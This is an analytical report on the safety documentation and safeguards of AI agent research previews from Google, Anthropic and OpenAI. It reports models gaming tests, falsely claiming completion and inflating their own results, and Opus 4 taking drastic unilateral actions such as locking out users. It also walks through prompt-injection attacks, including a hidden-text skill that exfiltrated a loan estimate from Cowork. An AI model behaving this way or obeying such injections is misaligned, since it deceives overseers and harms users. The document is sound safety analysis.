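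Google named prompt injection as a risk in the card but did not report how often attacks succeeded or how often the model failed to ask for confirmation. For most other matters, it referred readers to the safety evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The main new danger in a browser agent is that it may follow instructions on a web page it has opened, and those evaluations cannot show how well a model resists them. The card does include detailed capability scores, such as 69.0% on Online-Mind2Web, a web-task benchmark on which Operator had scored 61.3%.

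Google also declared the model "not in scope" for a Frontier Safety Framework assessment. It reasoned that developers could use the model only through the Computer Use tool, which limited it to controlling browsers and mobile interfaces.

This reasoning is weak, because people also use browsers to rent servers, write code and order laboratory supplies. Google relied on a description of the interface, whereas OpenAI had tested Operator, a similar agent, for biological risk and self-replication through the screen, so it could support its low ratings in those areas with results.

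Google could have made a stronger case by pointing out that it had already assessed Gemini 2.5 Pro and that its current framework does not require a new assessment for every later version of a model. Training a model to click accurately may well add little to what it can do in biology or AI research. The effect on cybersecurity is less clear, because the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold and Google had promised more frequent testing. Running some of the cybersecurity challenges through a browser would have shown whether screen control made a difference.

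Google published the card promptly for developers, but the public had already been using versions of the model. Google DeepMind wrote in the launch post that these versions had been powering Mariner and some agent features in Google Search. Google had also shared the model with outside developers in an early-access programme.

The model was still in preview more than six months later, according to Google's Chinese-language developer page *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 模型*, updated on April 29, 2026.

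### Model cards for later releases

Google now seems to publish cards for its main models much sooner. The index dates the Gemini 3 Pro card to November 18, 2025, and the Gemini 3.1 Pro card to February 19, 2026, which appear to be the models' release dates. The Gemini 3.8 Flash card is dated September 2, 2026, the day Google launched that model, according to iClarified's *Google Launches Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* (2026). These dates show when Google last published or updated each card, so if they are accurate, a card dated on launch day existed by then.

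Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30, 2026 (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026), but the index dates its card to October 13. Google may have published the card about two weeks late, or published it on time and revised it later.

Google has also released framework findings for newer models, including a report for Gemini 3. A reader commenting on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter objected that the outside testers of Gemini 3 were again unnamed, although the British parliamentarians had asked Google for those names three months earlier. The index lists the 2026 cards only by name and date, so it does not show how fully each one reports framework tests. Google's framework does not require it to publish those results, so the company could change its practice of publishing cards early.

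## Coding agents: Claude Code and Codex as research previews

Anthropic released a coding agent called Claude Code in February 2025. OpenAI launched its own, Codex, in May, four days before Google opened the Jules beta. Anthropic and OpenAI both called their agents research previews. Anthropic documented Claude Code only in the system card of the model behind it, while OpenAI wrote a separate addendum about Codex.

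A chat model can write a program, but the user must copy it into a file, run it and report any errors. A coding agent does those steps itself. It searches the project for the relevant files, edits them, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. To do this, it needs a command line, which gives it access to almost everything the user can reach on that computer. A single command can delete a folder, read a stored password or install software. If the agent also has a network connection, it can send the project's code to a stranger. It also reads text that other people wrote, such as bug reports and borrowed code, which could contain a hidden prompt injection.

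### Claude Code and the Claude 3.7 Sonnet card

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* announced Claude Code as a "limited research preview" on February 24, 2025, along with its underlying model. The agent worked from the developer's terminal and could edit files, write and run tests, use other command-line tools, and send code to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing projects.

Anthropic said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding so it could improve future models. Over the following weeks, it planned to make tool calls more reliable, support long-running commands, and improve the display and the model's understanding of its own abilities. None of these plans concerned safeguards. OpenAI had justified the Operator preview a month earlier as time to strengthen the agent's protections, but Anthropic made no such argument for Claude Code.

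The 43-page *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* mentions Claude Code by name only once, but it contains a full assessment of the model under the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic tested six versions of the model from different stages of training, gave its decision-makers the highest score any version achieved, and concluded that ASL-2 safeguards were still appropriate. It also thought there was a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

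Two groups of tests bear directly on a coding agent:

- **Software engineering:** the model solved an average of 9.65 out of 42 real programming problems that would each take a person more than an hour. That is 23%, against a warning threshold of 50%.
- **Hacking:** the model solved 13 of 23 easy challenges and 4 of 13 medium ones, up from 11 and 2 for its predecessor. With specialised attack software, it also stole all the target data in two of three simulated networks. Anthropic did not consider this an immediate danger, because the software worked only in those scenarios.

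For the hacking challenges, Anthropic gave the model a command line, Python and a code editor, much the same tools a coding agent has. These results are therefore better evidence about Claude Code than the 2024 tests were about computer use.

The evidence on prompt injection is harder to apply to Claude Code. Anthropic ran 176 tasks in settings that included coding, web browsing and email. The model resisted 74% of the attacks by itself and 88% with safeguards, which included classifiers that could halt it mid-task. But Anthropic reported the results under computer use, gave no separate figure for coding, and did not say whether the same classifiers protected Claude Code.

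The only mention of Claude Code concerns a different fault, which Anthropic called "special-casing". After several failed attempts to solve a problem, the model sometimes wrote code that returned the exact answers the tests expected, or changed the tests themselves. In one experiment it made a program about seven times faster, broke the calculations with further changes, and then inserted fixed values so the tests would pass. The final version was slower than the one it had abandoned, but the model described it as "much faster" in its summary.

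Anthropic's automated monitors found this behavior in training records, though user testing had not revealed it. The company partly corrected it before launch and advised developers to ask explicitly for general solutions and to watch for unexpected changes to test files. This advice was useful for Claude Code users because a developer who sees every test pass has little reason to check the code further.

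### Permission prompts

Claude Code's main safeguard was to ask the developer for permission before it acted. Anthropic's *Security* documentation page for the tool states that, as of September 2025, the agent had read-only access by default and had to ask before editing files, running tests or executing commands. The developer could approve an action once or allow it automatically from then on.

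A permission prompt gives the developer a chance to notice a strange command after the agent has read a malicious instruction. This works only if the developer reads each request and understands its effects. An agent may ask many times in an hour, and people who have approved twenty harmless requests are likely to approve the next one without much thought. Some harmful actions also look routine. For example, running a project's tests runs whatever code those tests contain.

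Anthropic published no test of these prompts in the February card, so early users of Claude Code had no figure comparable to the success rate OpenAI had published for Operator's confirmations. The comparison is slightly unfair, because Operator's model had to judge when to ask, whereas a program can enforce a rule that every edit needs approval. Such a rule may well be more reliable than a model's judgement, but it is still unclear how often developers approve something they should have refused.

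*Beyond permission prompts* later described a stronger protection, an enclosed environment for running commands called a sandbox. Developers could define which folders and network addresses the agent could reach from inside it. Anthropic said both limits were necessary. Without the network limit, a hijacked agent could send out private keys, and without the folder limit, it could escape the sandbox and regain network access. Anthropic released the sandbox as a research preview when Claude Code itself was already generally available.

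By June 2026, Anthropic offered an "auto" mode alongside a manual mode that asks before making edits or running commands. A developer's explicit rules about which actions to ask about or refuse still apply in auto mode, and an organisation can turn the mode off.

### General availability and the Claude 4 card

Anthropic ended the Claude Code preview on May 22, 2025, the same day it released Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It applied stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, to Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's capability threshold for help with weapons, not because Claude Code had become generally available.

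The system card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 again covered the models, though Anthropic tested coding agents in more depth than before. It added three sets of requests for malicious or borderline code, with 150 of the 250 requests clearly prohibited. Without additional safeguards, Opus 4 averaged a safety score of 88% and Sonnet 4 averaged 90%, compared with 85% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With safeguards, both new models scored close to 100%. Because the borderline sets also tested for excessive refusals, the averages do not show how often a model agreed to write plainly malicious code.

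Anthropic expanded the prompt injection test to about 600 scenarios. With safeguards, Opus 4 resisted 89% of the attacks and Sonnet 4 resisted 86%. The card lists 88% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with safeguards and 74% without, the same figures as for the 176 tasks in February. Anthropic may not have run the older model on the new scenarios, which would make the comparison unreliable. Either way, the results don't show that resistance had improved much by the time the preview ended.

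The most relevant new evaluation used Claude Code. Anthropic gave the agent programming tasks that it had secretly made impossible, for instance by putting an error in one of the tests. It ran the tasks in a sandbox and accepted every action the agent proposed. The agent could report the problem or cheat by finding a way to make the faulty test pass. In one task, the test expected the wrong value for an integral. Claude 3.7 Sonnet inserted the wrong value into its code, even after Anthropic told it not to do such things. Opus 4 also cheated without that instruction, but pointed out the error when given it.

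| Model | Cheated without the instruction | Cheated with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 78% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51% | 7% |

The model that developers had used during the preview therefore cheated on most of these tasks, regardless of its instructions. Such tasks are rare in ordinary work, but Anthropic already knew in February that the model tended to cheat, and could have run a test like this then.

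The table contains corrected figures. In May, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 cheated in 5% of cases with the instruction. It published the correct figure of 19% in August, in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, and corrected the original card in September. The caption under the corrected table still gives the reduction from the instruction as more than ninefold for Opus 4, although the new figures imply less than threefold.

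Anthropic also found that Opus 4 often took drastic action on its own initiative in tests where the user was doing something seriously wrong and the model had a command line and an instruction such as "take initiative". For example, it locked the user out of a system or emailed journalists and the police. Anthropic advised caution with such instructions. The finding matters for coding agents because a command line makes these actions possible, and an agent that misread the situation could take them against an innocent user.

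Anthropic accepted every action, so it measured the model without the human check that Claude Code normally relies on. This was the right way to find out what the model would do, but it left the permission prompts as untested as they had been in February.

### Codex and its addendum

OpenAI launched Codex on May 16, 2025, and published the eight-page *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) the same day. Codex ran on codex-1, a version of o3 that OpenAI had trained further on real programming tasks.

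Claude Code ran on the developer's computer, but Codex ran in a container, an isolated environment on OpenAI's servers. For each task, OpenAI copied the user's project into a new container, installed the software it needed, and then cut off internet access before the model started work. The model could edit the files and run commands inside the container. When it finished, the user saw a list of changed lines and a log of the agent's actions, and decided whether to keep the changes. Google used a similar arrangement for Jules.

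OpenAI organised the addendum around four risks: a user might request something harmful, the agent might make a mistake, it might falsely claim to have finished, or a prompt injection might hijack it. For each risk, OpenAI listed the protections and, in most cases, a test result.

OpenAI's work on harmful requests concentrated on malware. Codex refused 97% of requests in a large synthetic test and 98% in a smaller set written by policy experts. OpenAI also built one monitor to detect attempts to create malware and another for other prohibited tasks, but did not report how accurate they were. Codex-1 scored 0.98 on the StrongREJECT jailbreak benchmark, about the same as o3's 0.97.

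A serious problem in early testing was that Codex often falsely reported completing tasks that were extremely difficult or impossible. In training, OpenAI placed the model in situations where important files were missing, rewarded it for admitting the difficulty, and penalised reports that did not match its actions. The share of cases in which it correctly said it could not finish rose from 15% to 85%. That still leaves about one false or inadequate report in seven, on a test that resembled the training.

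Anthropic had found much the same fault in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Models learn to code largely by being rewarded when tests pass, so both companies' training could encourage them to look successful. According to OpenAI's o3 card, METR had also caught o3 cheating in about 1% of its task attempts. On one task, which involved making a program faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs.

Codex ignored 98% of the prompt injections in OpenAI's test. The two examples in the addendum, instructions to stop work and to print "HACKED!", are fairly mild. An attacker would be more interested in stealing code or adding a backdoor (a hidden way into the program). OpenAI listed both as possible harms but did not say whether the test included them. It also did not give the number of attacks, so the 98% figure does not show that Codex was safer than Claude Code.

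The container was a stronger protection than the model's own resistance to malicious instructions. With the internet off, Codex could not read malicious web pages, and if an instruction hidden in the project fooled it, it could not send the user's code anywhere. A hijacked agent could still write a backdoor into the project, and then only the user's review could keep the backdoor out of the finished program.

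### The framework finding for Codex

OpenAI applied its Preparedness Framework to this preview and told users so on the first day. It stated in the addendum that its Safety Advisory Group had determined that codex-1 was not High in any of the framework's three categories.

OpenAI relied on the assessment of o3, published a month earlier, instead of reporting new severe-risk tests for codex-1. It argued that the additional training had made the model's code more human-like and safer without substantially changing its frontier capabilities. As evidence, it said codex-1 performed about as well on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming problems, as the version of o3 announced in December 2024.

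This argument is convincing for biology, because practice at writing software is unlikely to teach a model much about pathogens. It is weaker for cybersecurity, because SWE-bench measures whether a model can repair code, and a model might get better at finding and exploiting flaws without getting much better at repairing them. Running a few of the hacking challenges from o3's assessment would have tested this directly.

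Pattern Labs, a security company, tested o3 before its release and found that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The company concluded that o3 would be of limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. A modest improvement from further training on coding would therefore probably not have raised codex-1 to OpenAI's High threshold.

### Internet access after 18 days

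On June 3, OpenAI let users connect Codex to the internet while it worked, though the setting was off by default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned of "complex tradeoffs" and told people to read about the risks carefully, in a post reproduced in *Codex agent internet access* (Willison, 2025). The same day, OpenAI began offering Codex to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan. Enterprise customers had to wait for the internet option, according to ITdaily.

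Developers had good reasons to want internet access, since an agent without it cannot look up documentation or install a missing package during a task. But in the May addendum, OpenAI had listed the lack of internet access as a protection against three of its four risks: harmful requests, mistakes and prompt injection. Users who turned on access weakened their protection against all three. The addendum contains no results for an agent with internet access, so its 98% score for prompt injection does not show how Codex would handle hostile web pages.

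OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, the documentation for the feature, illustrates the danger with a short script that an attacker might leave for Codex to find. If Codex runs it, the script sends the description of the user's latest code change to the attacker's server. OpenAI advises users to allow only the access they need. They can restrict Codex to approved websites and limit the types of request it can make, for instance by letting it fetch pages but not upload files. Restricting the websites is probably more important, because an agent can also leak a secret by including it in the address of a page it fetches.

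The change did not undermine the framework finding in the same way. OpenAI had based that finding on the model's capabilities, and the model was no more capable with the connection than o3, which could already browse the web. The change instead affected users' everyday protection, which the Preparedness Framework does not cover.

OpenAI has since introduced an "Elevated Risk" label for features of this kind. *Elevated Risk labels* explains that some network-related features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry has not yet fully solved. Users can decide whether to accept those risks. "Elevated Risk" is a more informative warning than "research preview" because a finished feature can still be dangerous to turn on.

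### The end of the Codex preview

OpenAI published its next Codex document, the *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), on September 15, when it introduced the GPT-5-Codex model. Developers could run this model on their own computers or in OpenAI's cloud. In May, OpenAI had noted that an agent on a user's computer could accidentally destroy data or damage its settings, and had presented the container as the protection against this. When developers used the model locally, the project's files could be on the same machine as their other files.

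OpenAI declared Codex generally available on October 6, three weeks after the addendum. Users therefore had recent documentation when the preview ended, but OpenAI had written it because of the new model, not the change of label.

OpenAI also published a system card for a later coding model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, in November and an addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex in December. The *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) has separate sections on the agent's sandbox, network access and cybersecurity risks. By then OpenAI was treating local use and internet access as permanent parts of the product.

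### A model's card or a product's addendum

Anthropic's approach has a practical advantage because the model's card applied to everyone using the same Claude model, whether through Anthropic's chat service, its API or other companies' coding tools, such as Cursor. A document about Claude Code alone would have been of little use to most of them. Severe risks also depend mainly on the model, and Anthropic published far more evidence on those risks in February than OpenAI did in its eight-page document, though OpenAI's readers could find much of the remaining evidence in the o3 card.

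A product addendum is more useful to a developer who wants to know what could happen to her project. The Codex addendum described where the agent ran, what it could access and what would limit the damage from a successful attack. Anthropic's card reported how often the model resisted prompt injections across several settings, but not what a successful one could do on her own computer. Anthropic covered permissions in its product documentation instead. Such documentation explains how a safeguard is supposed to work but doesn't report how often it fails.

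Under both approaches, safety documents can fall behind the product. Anthropic and OpenAI published new ones when they released new models, but an agent can gain important capabilities between models. OpenAI added internet access to Codex without changing codex-1, and the addendum was out of date on that point within three weeks. Anthropic gave Claude Code a sandbox, and later an auto mode, that the February and May cards could not have covered. A short update to the existing document would solve much of this problem, and OpenAI had already published one for Operator in March 2025.

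### The first High rating in cybersecurity, and the previews of 2026

OpenAI said GPT-5.2-Codex had "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" than earlier versions. Seven weeks later, on February 5, 2026, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity at launch. It did this as a precaution, just as it had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology the year before.

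The rating weakens the argument OpenAI made about the original Codex in May 2025, that training a general model to code made little difference to its severe risks. Nine months later, a coding model was the first to need the High classification for cyberattacks. Coding and hacking skills overlap, since a programmer who can find a flaw to repair it can usually see how to exploit it. Developers can therefore no longer assume that a new coding agent has the same cybersecurity rating as the general model it came from.

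OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a smaller and faster version of GPT-5.3-Codex, as a research preview a week after the original. It did not treat Spark as High because, after running its baseline evaluations, it saw no plausible chance that the model would reach the High threshold in cybersecurity or biology. This is the framework's test for coverage, so OpenAI justified the decision by the model's capability, not its preview label.

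It is less clear whether OpenAI assessed Codex Security separately. This agent, also released as a research preview in 2026, searches a project for security flaws and proposes fixes. If it runs on a model that OpenAI already treats as High, the existing assessment and safeguards may be enough under the framework. OpenAI also trains its coding models to be careful with requests that could help an attacker. There is still a case for testing the agent separately, because it has to find real weaknesses to be useful, and the same list of weaknesses would be valuable to someone who had stolen the code.

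## Claude for Chrome and Claude Cowork: new products on models already assessed

When OpenAI connected Codex to the internet, it changed what the agent could reach without changing the model. Anthropic did something similar on a larger scale with two research previews. Claude for Chrome, a browser extension released in August 2025, let Claude act on websites in the user's own browser. Claude Cowork, a desktop agent released in January 2026, let Claude work on files on the user's computer.

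Anthropic had already published system cards for the models it offered at the time. It does not appear to have published a separate card for either product, and it did not mention its Responsible Scaling Policy in either launch post.

### The first tests of Claude for Chrome

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* announced the extension on August 25, 2025, for 1,000 subscribers to its expensive Max plan. Anthropic recruited them through a waiting list and asked for people who were comfortable with Claude acting in their browser and whose setups were not safety-critical or otherwise sensitive. This was more careful than OpenAI's selection of early Operator users by price and country, but Anthropic did not explain how it would check applicants' setups.

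For the 2024 computer use beta, Anthropic had advised developers to run the agent on a separate virtual machine, away from sensitive data. That advice is of little use for an extension, because people install it in the browser where they read their email and do their work. Anthropic relied on other protections:

- Users could grant or revoke access to each website.
- Claude asked before high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data.
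- Anthropic blocked some categories of site, including financial services, adult content and pirated content.

Anthropic also revised the model's standing instructions on sensitive data and began testing classifiers to detect suspicious instructions. It advised users to start with trusted sites and to avoid sites with financial, legal or medical information. Users could choose an experimental "autonomous mode", in which Claude asked for confirmation less often but kept some safeguards for highly sensitive actions.

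Anthropic tested the extension in this mode against 123 prompt injection cases covering 29 attack scenarios. The attack success rate was 23.6% without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one attack, before Anthropic added the safeguards, Claude deleted messages without asking the user because of an email that seemed to come from the user's employer and gave "mailbox hygiene" as the reason. With the safeguards, Claude recognised the email as probable phishing.

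The 11.2% rate was close to the failure rates in the Claude 4 system card, which came from a different set of scenarios. The card therefore gave a fair idea of the model's general weakness, but it could not show which attacks were specific to browsers.

Anthropic tested four of those separately, including form fields hidden in a page's code and instructions placed in a web address or tab title, where an agent might read them and a person would not. The new safeguards reduced the success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic did not give the number of attempts, but 35.7% could come from as few as 14. With only 14 attempts, attacks with a true success rate of 10% would all fail almost a quarter of the time, so the 0% result may be less reassuring than it looks.

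Willison (2025) called 11.2% "a catastrophic failure rate" and doubted that releasing such agents without fully reliable protection was a good idea. He also noted that Anthropic did not recommend autonomous mode. With ordinary confirmations switched on, users could have stopped some of the attacks, so the rate of harm was probably lower. Anthropic published no figure for the default settings, which it wanted people to use.

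### From 1,000 users to every paid plan

Anthropic wanted to bring the success rates "much closer to zero" before making the extension more widely available, but did not set a target. On November 24, after three months, it opened the extension to all Max subscribers and changed the label from research preview to beta.

This time Anthropic published results to support the decision. In a post on its prompt injection defences, Anthropic described an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and adapted them over 100 attempts in each test environment. It compared the safeguards from the original launch with the improved ones:

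| Model | Attack success without safeguards | With launch safeguards | With improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The product's safeguards made more difference than the model. Improving the safeguards while keeping Sonnet 4 cut the attack success rate from 10.7% to 2.0%, whereas moving to the much newer Opus 4.5 with the launch safeguards would have cut it only to 7.6%. An assessment of the model alone would have missed most of this improvement.

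The launch safeguards also did worse here than in August, when they halved the attack success rate on the original 123 cases. This time they reduced it by less than a quarter for Sonnet 4 and hardly at all for Opus 4.5. Testing against a fixed set of attacks had probably made the safeguards look more effective than they were.

The 1.4% figure is the share of individual attacks that succeeded, but a real attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. The true chance is probably lower, because some environments are easier to attack than others and so the attempts are not independent. Anthropic did not publish the share of environments in which an attacker eventually succeeded. It acknowledged that a 1% success rate was still a meaningful risk and that no browser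 agent was immune.

Anthropic ran this preview much as it had promised. It started with a small group, improved the safeguards, measured the improvement and published the results when it expanded access. OpenAI had opened Operator to dozens of countries without publishing any such results. But Anthropic had also promised to learn from real use, and its post contains no data from the pilot, such as how many attacks the first 1,000 users encountered. The improvement may have come largely from internal testing that did not depend on the pilot.

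On December 18, Anthropic extended the beta to its Pro, Team and Enterprise plans. It cited months of real-world testing but gave no new results. Administrators could now restrict the extension to approved sites. By then Anthropic had added scheduled tasks, the ability to work across several tabs, and a connection to Claude Code. Scheduled tasks can presumably run while the user isn't watching, and the connection passes material from web pages to an agent that can use a command line. Anthropic did not say whether the November tests had covered these features.

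The Claude Mythos 5 system card reports a later gain against prompt injection, but the gain was measured on an outside benchmark, so it doesn't show how far the extension has improved on 1.4%.

### Cowork and its launch warnings

Anthropic released Cowork on January 12, 2026, as a research preview for Max subscribers with Macs. Anthropic built it on Claude Code. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) described it as a way for non-developers to use Claude the way developers use Claude Code. The user chooses a folder, and Claude can read, edit and create files in it. For example, it can sort and rename downloads or turn screenshots into an expense spreadsheet.

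Cowork launched to every Max subscriber with a Mac. Max cost $100 or $200 a month (Willison, 2026, *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic’s general agent*). Anthropic opened Cowork, still as a research preview, to $20-a-month Pro subscribers four days later, to Team and Enterprise customers on January 23, and to Windows users on February 10. It reached all paid plans in 11 days, whereas Claude for Chrome, which started with 1,000 users, had taken almost four months.

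In the Cowork launch post, Anthropic said that Claude could not read or edit anything users had not given it access to, and that it would ask before taking "any significant actions". It warned that Claude could delete local files if instructed to, and might misunderstand an instruction. It also warned of prompt injection and said it had built "sophisticated defenses" against it. Unlike in the Chrome post, Anthropic did not report how often those defences failed.

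Anthropic gave more specific advice on a support page. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), it told users to:

- avoid giving Cowork access to files with sensitive information;
- limit the Chrome extension and internet access to trusted sites;
- watch for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

The first piece of advice is hard to follow with a product for organising users' own documents, since expense records and downloads often contain account numbers or addresses. To follow the last, users must know what a suspicious action looks like. A developer using Claude Code might question a command that sends a file to an outside service, but someone sorting receipts might not recognise it.

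Cowork did have a strong protection that did not depend on the user. It ran code in a full virtual machine, as Willison (2026) later reported, and the machine blocked connections to almost all outside addresses. Anthropic gave Cowork's less technical users more isolation by default than it had given the first users of Claude Code.

### A stolen loan estimate

Two days after the launch, the security company PromptArmor published a way through that isolation. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* demonstrated the attack with a folder of confidential property documents:

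1. The user gave Cowork access to the folder.
2. The user uploaded a document found online, which claimed to be a "skill", a file of instructions that teaches Claude a task. It contained a prompt injection in tiny white text.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the folder with the help of the skill.
4. The hidden text told Claude to upload the largest file it could find to the attacker's own Anthropic account, and Claude did so.

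The stolen file was a loan estimate with financial figures and partial social security numbers. The virtual machine allowed the upload because it treated Anthropic's service as a trusted destination, although an attacker could have an account there. The user never saw a request to approve the upload, despite the promise about significant actions.

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smallest model line. In a separate test, it used a malicious technical guide to make Opus 4.5 send out customer records the same way. Opus 4.5 was the most resistant model in Anthropic's browser tests, but the attack still worked. PromptArmor did not report how many attempts it needed, so its demonstrations do not show how often the attack would work.

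Anthropic knew about the route before Cowork existed. Johann Rehberger, who had also hijacked the 2024 computer use beta, had reported it the previous October, and according to PromptArmor, Anthropic acknowledged the flaw but didn't fix it. PromptArmor says he found it in Claude's chat service, while Security Boulevard says he found it in Claude Code. Anthropic then released Cowork, whose main purpose was to handle people's files, with the known flaw.

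The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* questioned whether security had received enough attention, since Anthropic said it had built Cowork in a week and a half. The flaw predated Cowork, but the short schedule left little time to consider how much more it would matter in the new product.

*Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) reported on January 16 that Anthropic at first stressed the user's responsibility to monitor the agent, then confirmed that it planned to update the virtual machine. Anthropic opened Cowork to Pro subscribers the same day. If the update was still pending, Anthropic offered the agent to more people while a publicly described attack still worked. Anthropic later closed the exfiltration route by changing how the virtual machine connects to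 its service, according to InfoQ (2026).

Critics objected more to the reliance on users than to the flaw. PromptArmor quoted Willison's view that it was unfair to tell non-programmers to watch for signs of prompt injection. Margaret Cunningham of the security company Darktrace told Apostol that people with technical knowledge can isolate an agent or avoid risky connections, so those without it bear more of the risk. Anthropic had warned everyone and labelled the product a research preview, but a warning protects only people who can act on it, and most of the people Anthropic designed Cowork for could not.

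### Audit logs and regulated work

Anthropic also left Cowork out of the records that businesses use to check what happened on their accounts. According to an Anthropic support article archived on March 31, 2026, Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, which a company's compliance staff use to retrieve its Claude records. Cowork stored its conversation history on each user's own computer. Anthropic told customers who needed an audit trail not to enable Cowork for "regulated workloads".

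Companies could still track usage, costs and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. But Anthropic said this did not replace audit logging. After a theft like the one PromptArmor demonstrated, an employer might have had to examine the employee's computer to find out which file had been stolen.

Anthropic was open about the limitation, and a bank or hospital that read the article would have known to wait. But the company offered Cowork to Team and Enterprise customers in January and still had not added the missing records more than two months later. Here customers could learn something useful from the preview label, since a finished business product would normally come with such records.

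Anthropic has since filled part of the gap. Its announcement, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, says Enterprise customers can retrieve Cowork prompts, responses and tool activity, along with the user's identity and the time. The feature is itself in beta. The announcement does not mention audit logs or data exports, or say whether Cowork is now suitable for regulated work. Anthropic's Compliance API support page lists Cowork sessions for Enterprise plans only, so Team customers still seem unable to retrieve these records.

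### Does a new product need its own assessment?

Anthropic probably complied with its Responsible Scaling Policy in both launches. Version 2.2, in force from May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model if the model's capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or if the required ASL-3 safeguards were in place. Both conditions depend on the model. The six-month rule in the 2024 policy didn't require a new comprehensive assessment for either product, because Claude for Chrome appeared three months after the Claude 4 models and Cowork about seven weeks after Opus 4.5.

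Anthropic has kept this focus on models. When it released Opus 4.5, it promised that, for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, it would report on the risk of sabotage by the model itself. That promise did not require a report when Anthropic gave Opus 4.5 access to people's files. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of the policy, again presented it as a way to reduce catastrophic risks. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary by the research organisation GovAI, describes those risks as coming from Anthropic's models.

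There are good reasons to assess models rather than every product built on them. Using a model to sort files does not add to the information it contains about pathogens. Anthropic already tests its models' hacking skills with a command line, which is more useful for hacking than a browser extension. Developers had also used Claude Code for almost a year before Cowork gave other people much the same abilities. Full assessments take time, and a company that ran one for every new product might test less thoroughly. Anthropic lengthened its testing interval in 2024 because of the same concern.

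However, a developer still has to check whether a product's tools add to the severe risks, as ChatGPT agent's biology results suggested. Anthropic could have published a page of reasoning on this for Claude for Chrome and Cowork, as it did for computer use in 2024, and the argument would probably have been sound. Without such a page, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic considered the question.

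For everyday harms, the case for a separate assessment is much stronger. The theft that PromptArmor demonstrated required a model that obeyed the hidden text, a folder with something worth stealing, a route out of the virtual machine, and no request for approval. Only the first is a property of the model. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, likewise says the same injection that leaks a conversation from a chatbot can make Cowork take files, run commands and send messages in the user's name.

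In *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, PromptArmor reported stealing files from Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, with a high success rate even when the agent ran on the newer Claude Opus 4.7. PromptArmor traced the problem to Microsoft's decision to let the agent send some emails and Teams messages without approval. Because Microsoft introduced this weakness, Anthropic could not have found it by testing Opus 4.7.

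No model in Anthropic's November tests came close to never obeying a stranger's instructions. Someone who favours model-level testing might rightly say that this access would not matter if a model never did. Until then, the damage from a successful injection depends on what the product lets the agent reach, and the people deciding whether to launch need to know that.

A separate assessment alone would not have prevented the Cowork flaw, though, because Anthropic already knew about it. The company had no public rule requiring it to close known routes for stealing data before giving an agent access to people's files. It could follow such a rule without weeks of weapons tests, by listing what a new product can reach and how data can leave it, reviewing unresolved security reports, and measuring the attack success rate at the default settings. Even a few days of this work would have noticeably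 delayed a product built in a week and a half, but Anthropic had had Rehberger's report since October.

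## Claude Mythos Preview: a model restricted because of its capabilities

On April 7, 2026, twelve weeks after launching Cowork, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it also labelled a "research preview". The model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations. It was the company's most capable model, and it came with a system card of more than 240 pages and a separate risk report of about 60.

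### Who had access, and on what terms

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. The terms restricted participants to cybersecurity work, such as looking for flaws in their own systems and in open-source software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage during the preview. Afterwards, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

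Anthropic monitored the partners for misuse but did not block their cybersecurity requests, explaining that blocking would have hindered the defenders the programme was meant to help. Its classifiers sorted suspicious activity into three groups, ranging from work that is almost never innocent, such as developing computer worms, to work that is usually innocent, such as detecting vulnerabilities. Anthropic kept its blocking classifiers for chemical and biological weapons.

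If someone had used a partner's stolen login for an attack, Anthropic might have noticed, but its classifiers would not have stopped the model from answering. The choice of partners was therefore the main safeguard against cyber misuse. OpenAI had also used a limited preview as a safeguard for Operator, but it was one of several.

### Why Anthropic withheld general release

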